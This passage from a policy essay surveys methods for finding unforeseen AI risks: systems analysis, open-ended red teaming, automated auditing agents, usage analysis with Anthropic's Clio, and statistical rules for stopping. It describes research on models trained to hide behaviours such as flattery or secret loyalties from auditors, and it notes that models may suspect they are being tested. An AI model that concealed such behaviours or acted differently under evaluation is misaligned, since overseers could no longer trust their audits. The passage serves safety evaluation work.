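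They also consider harm from both success and failure. A chatbot could hurt someone because it is very persuasive or because it fails to recognise a crisis, and a chatbot with both traits would be worse. More thorough assessments use a matrix that pairs each aspect with the others to reveal such combinations, much as chemical engineers check pairs of substances.

For each scenario, assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, which run from better than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. They reach the likelihood in steps. For misuse of a dangerous ability, a simple version is:

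*P*(harm) = *P*(the ability exists) × *P*(someone misuses it, if it exists) × *P*(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Assessors must also allow for how often the chain could begin, because a harm that is very unlikely for any one user can be close to certain across all of a product's users. Roughly 560,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If an update gave each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, the expected number of cases would be 5.6. If the cases were independent, the chance of at least one would be above 99%.

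The final report shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, because an average could hide a grave danger among many small ones. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions, so a critic can dispute a particular step. Companies could use this method to produce some of the numbers that Collman and colleagues want.

There is less evidence for this method than for STPA. Expert reviewers liked it, but its workbook was still an early version in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues had not yet published a full case study. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". They concede that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples they are given, that a deep assessment needs scarce experts, and that some unknown risks will remain.

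Both kinds of analysis are most useful early, while the company can still change its plans. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI developers' safety arguments for relying too heavily on tests of a finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, with testing as one step among many.

### Red teaming without fixed categories

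No analysis on paper can show how a new model will actually behave. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to find out through open-ended red teaming, and they explain how it would fit into the rest of a company's work:

1. Staff review published research and catalogues of AI risks. They may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they must document the reasons.
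2. Before the final training run, they write scenarios for the risks they have found and decide which test results would call for protection.
3. During training and before release, an internal team and an outside team explore the model for anything the scenarios missed. They follow a systematic method, and have the necessary expertise, time, resources and access. The developer promises not to interfere with the outside team or suppress its findings.
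4. Reviewers sort the findings in stages, with each stage more thorough than the last. Early on, they might use a fishbone diagram, which groups the possible causes of a problem.
5. If a finding is both new and severe, staff work out how it could lead to real harm and revise the risk assessment.

A confirmed finding can then become a category with its own if-then commitment, based on how much risk the company has said it will accept.

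For example, an outside psychiatrist playing a patient who thinks his neighbours are spying on him might notice that the chatbot agrees. Reviewers would first check whether this also happens with other beliefs and in longer conversations. If it does, clinicians would judge how much such replies could worsen an illness, and staff would estimate how many users might be affected. The company could then add a category with a test based on simulated conversations and a rate of agreement above which it will not release the model.

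A security expert testing the same chatbot might never have tried this. Campos and colleagues rightly require relevant expertise, but a company can't know which experts it needs for a danger nobody has thought of. Recruiting testers from many fields reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The testers' findings also need to affect the company's decisions, which they did not in the GPT-4o case.

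### Automated searches for unexpected behaviour

Human testers are expensive, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as investigators. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an agent finds. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid disclosing it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

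The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary chat and in 58.0% with its most effective tool, in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. With this tool, the investigator found more than 80% of behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less with those learned from example conversations.

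The investigator scored 30.9%, slightly worse than with chat alone, when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that builds conversations from starting instructions. Petri's default instructions cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage. The transcripts helped the investigator notice models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. A list of starting scenarios can therefore narrow a search that is meant to be open.

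The success rates are probably higher than they would be in a real search, because the investigator knew there was something to find and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. In a real search, false alarms waste staff time. An agent that sees a few orange cats, for example, may report that the model prefers orange cats. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, counted such false alarms in five harmless tasks, such as finding out when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When AI agents relied on their own judgement, about 40% to nearly 100% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method.

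The researchers reduced the false alarms by testing each suspected pattern on new queries. The test gives the pattern an evidence score, *E*, which averages no more than 1 if the pattern isn't real. Suppose that an agent investigates *K* suspicions and will accept a share α of false reports. It may report its *k* strongest findings if the weakest of them satisfies:

*E* ≥ *K* / (α × *k*)

An agent that investigates more suspicions needs stronger evidence for any one finding. With 20 suspicions and a 10% limit on false reports, a lone finding needs a score of at least 200 (20 ÷ 0.1), while four findings reported together need at least 50 each. With 200 suspicions, both thresholds are ten times higher.

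This procedure brought false reports down to around the 10% target, but the agents also made 36% fewer true discoveries on the same number of queries. A newer version, which adjusts to the number of suspicions the agent actually tests, found more while keeping to the limit. A strict limit may still be wrong for severe dangers, where missing a hazard is far worse than spending time on a false report. Campos and colleagues' stages of review suit these dangers better, because staff can follow up weak signals with little effort and save the demanding tests for those that remain.

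Madras and colleagues told their agents what kind of behaviour to look for, so the searches were only partly open. They could check whether a reported pattern was real by testing it with 100 new queries, but nobody can say what share of all patterns the agents missed because, as they point out, no complete list of any model's behaviours exists. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the behaviour an automated auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the auditor receives. The model may also suspect that it is being tested, as several models did in AISI's simulations.

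### Learning from use

Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that a released model takes part in far more conversations than any test can simulate, so users routinely encounter behaviour that testers never saw. Those conversations could be studied directly, but many are private. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in them while protecting users' privacy.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes Clio's main steps. A model extracts some feature of each conversation, usually what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a model grades the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for privacy. *CLIOPATRA* reports that it is possible to extract private information despite these protections.

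Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations without needing a list of harms to look for. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic used it on millions of conversations and found new forms of coordinated misuse, such as automated spam from multiple accounts. The paper also proposes using Clio to watch for unknown dangers at uncertain times, such as before a major election or after the release of a new AI capability.

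None of the six companies compared at the start lists spam in its framework, but spam is an old and fairly minor harm, so this was a new pattern of a familiar abuse. User distress is a better example of a serious harm missing from a framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not list it, and usage data helped the company estimate how many users were affected, although OpenAI had already decided what to count.

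Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can find. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 50,000 conversations and Anthropic analyses a million, about 20 conversations will show it. Even if Clio grouped all 20 together, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove them. Clio can miss more common harms too, if the feature it extracts doesn't capture them. A summary of what users wanted might read "advice about a family argument", with no sign that the model had encouraged someone's paranoia. Extracting a second feature, such as how the model responded, would help.

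Searching records for a known kind of event avoids the first problem, but the search is no longer open-ended. It can also miss cases, as Anthropic's first review of its cyber tests did.

Incident databases collect reports from many companies and users, so they can reveal patterns that no single developer would see. Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to consult them for examples of harm. Such reports can also reveal problems that analysts overlook. Hospital records, for example, showed missed antibiotic doses that analysts had overlooked.

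But someone has to recognise the pattern, which was hard in OSHA's database because no entry was labelled "reactive". A database that sorts AI incidents under existing threat categories could hide a new kind of harm in the same way. Keeping full descriptions of incidents and periodically re-sorting them would make this less likely.

Studying how people use a model can only reveal harm that has already begun. A company may still have time to correct the model if the harm is flattery or spam, but it would be too late if the harm is a pandemic weapon. Developers therefore have to find the most severe dangers through analysis and testing.

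### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it is best at finding | What it tends to miss | Main cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA and probabilistic risk assessment | Unlisted routes to a known loss, including human and management errors | Losses nobody named, and causes nobody knows | Months of skilled analysts' time | Any expert with the diagrams and written assumptions |
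| Open-ended red teaming | Unforeseen behaviour in a model | Harms that depend on real users or build up slowly | Expert testers, computing and follow-up of false alarms | Outside testers with access to the same model |
| Usage analysis and incident databases | Unforeseen harms in ordinary use, and small harms that add up | Rare events, and anything that has not yet happened | Computing, staff and some loss of privacy | Mostly the company, which holds the conversations |

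The 2026 incidents happened through routes that were not on the lists, and STPA would have been well suited to finding them. An analyst drawing the control structure of a cyber test would have had to ask who controls the internet connection and how that person would know it was open. Red teaming is well suited to finding surprising model behavior, and usage analysis is the only one of these methods that can measure how many people a harm affects.

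Searching for risks cannot reverse a company's decision to exclude a harm, but new evidence can make that decision harder to defend. If usage data showed that persuasion or emotional dependence was causing serious harm, a company could no longer argue that the danger was too poorly understood to include.

Outsiders can check an STPA without repeating it by confirming that the analysts asked all four questions about every command, but they would still need the company to describe its organisation honestly. They can check red teaming by repeating a reported finding on the same model, though a missing finding is much harder to detect. Usage analysis is the hardest to verify, because the privacy rules that protect users also keep out independent researchers. A regulator could inspect the procedure and the group summaries without reading the conversations.

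Each method can also use findings from the others. A pattern in usage data can become a test for the next model, as emotional reliance did at OpenAI, and analysts can add a red team's discovery to the next STPA as a loss or a cause.

### When to stop searching

A common objection to open-ended search is that it never finishes, so a company can't budget for it or prove that it has complied. This applies least to STPA, which ends when analysts have worked through the diagram. A system with 20 commands raises 80 questions in the third step. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues sets no fixed number of scenarios, but assessors must write down why they have examined enough of one aspect before moving to the next.

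The simplest rule for when to stop red teaming is a fixed budget. Madras and colleagues' agents stop after a set number of queries, and Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator stops after writing 25,000 tokens (units of text, usually shorter than a word). Early results can show where to spend the budget. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict whether a cheap or an expensive model would be better at provoking a particular output. A budget makes the work predictable, but reaching it gives a company no information about the dangers that remain.

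Once testers know what harm they are looking for, they can calculate how much a clean result is worth. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities: a model produces the harm at rate *p*, or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

For a harm that occurs in 1% of replies, 458 clean prompts reduce these odds tenfold, and a company could reasonably stop there. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 replies, the same reduction takes about 460,000 clean prompts. If the harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds, and a company needs another kind of evidence.

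A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones needs fewer trials. If testers can provoke the harm in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model but only 10% on a safe one, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Kaur's rule is therefore a reason to use skilled testers rather than more prompts, but a company cannot use it to decide when to stop looking for harms it has not yet named.

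A statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next finding will be of a new type. Testers sort their findings by type, count the types that have appeared exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of findings. If a team has 200 findings and 10 of them are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 5%. The company could decide in advance to stop testing once the estimate falls below some limit.

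*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate for a different purpose, gives a bound on its error. With *N* findings, the true chance differs from the estimate by no more than the following amount, except with probability γ:

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / *N*)

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), an estimate based on 200 findings could be off by about 36 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would be almost useless. With 10,000 findings, it could be off by about 5 points. An automated search might produce that many findings, but a human team probably wouldn't.

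The bound also assumes that each finding is an independent draw from the same source. Real testers follow up their own discoveries and share ideas, so they may keep finding the same types of risk and conclude too early that few remain. Capture-recapture can also underestimate what remains when two teams think alike. Even when the chance of finding something new is low, the next discovery could be severe.

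A workable rule would combine these. The company would set a minimum budget before testing begins, keep testing while new types of finding appear, and publish its reasons for stopping. It would also name the events that restart the search. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest major model updates, newly discovered ways to exploit a model, and scheduled reviews.
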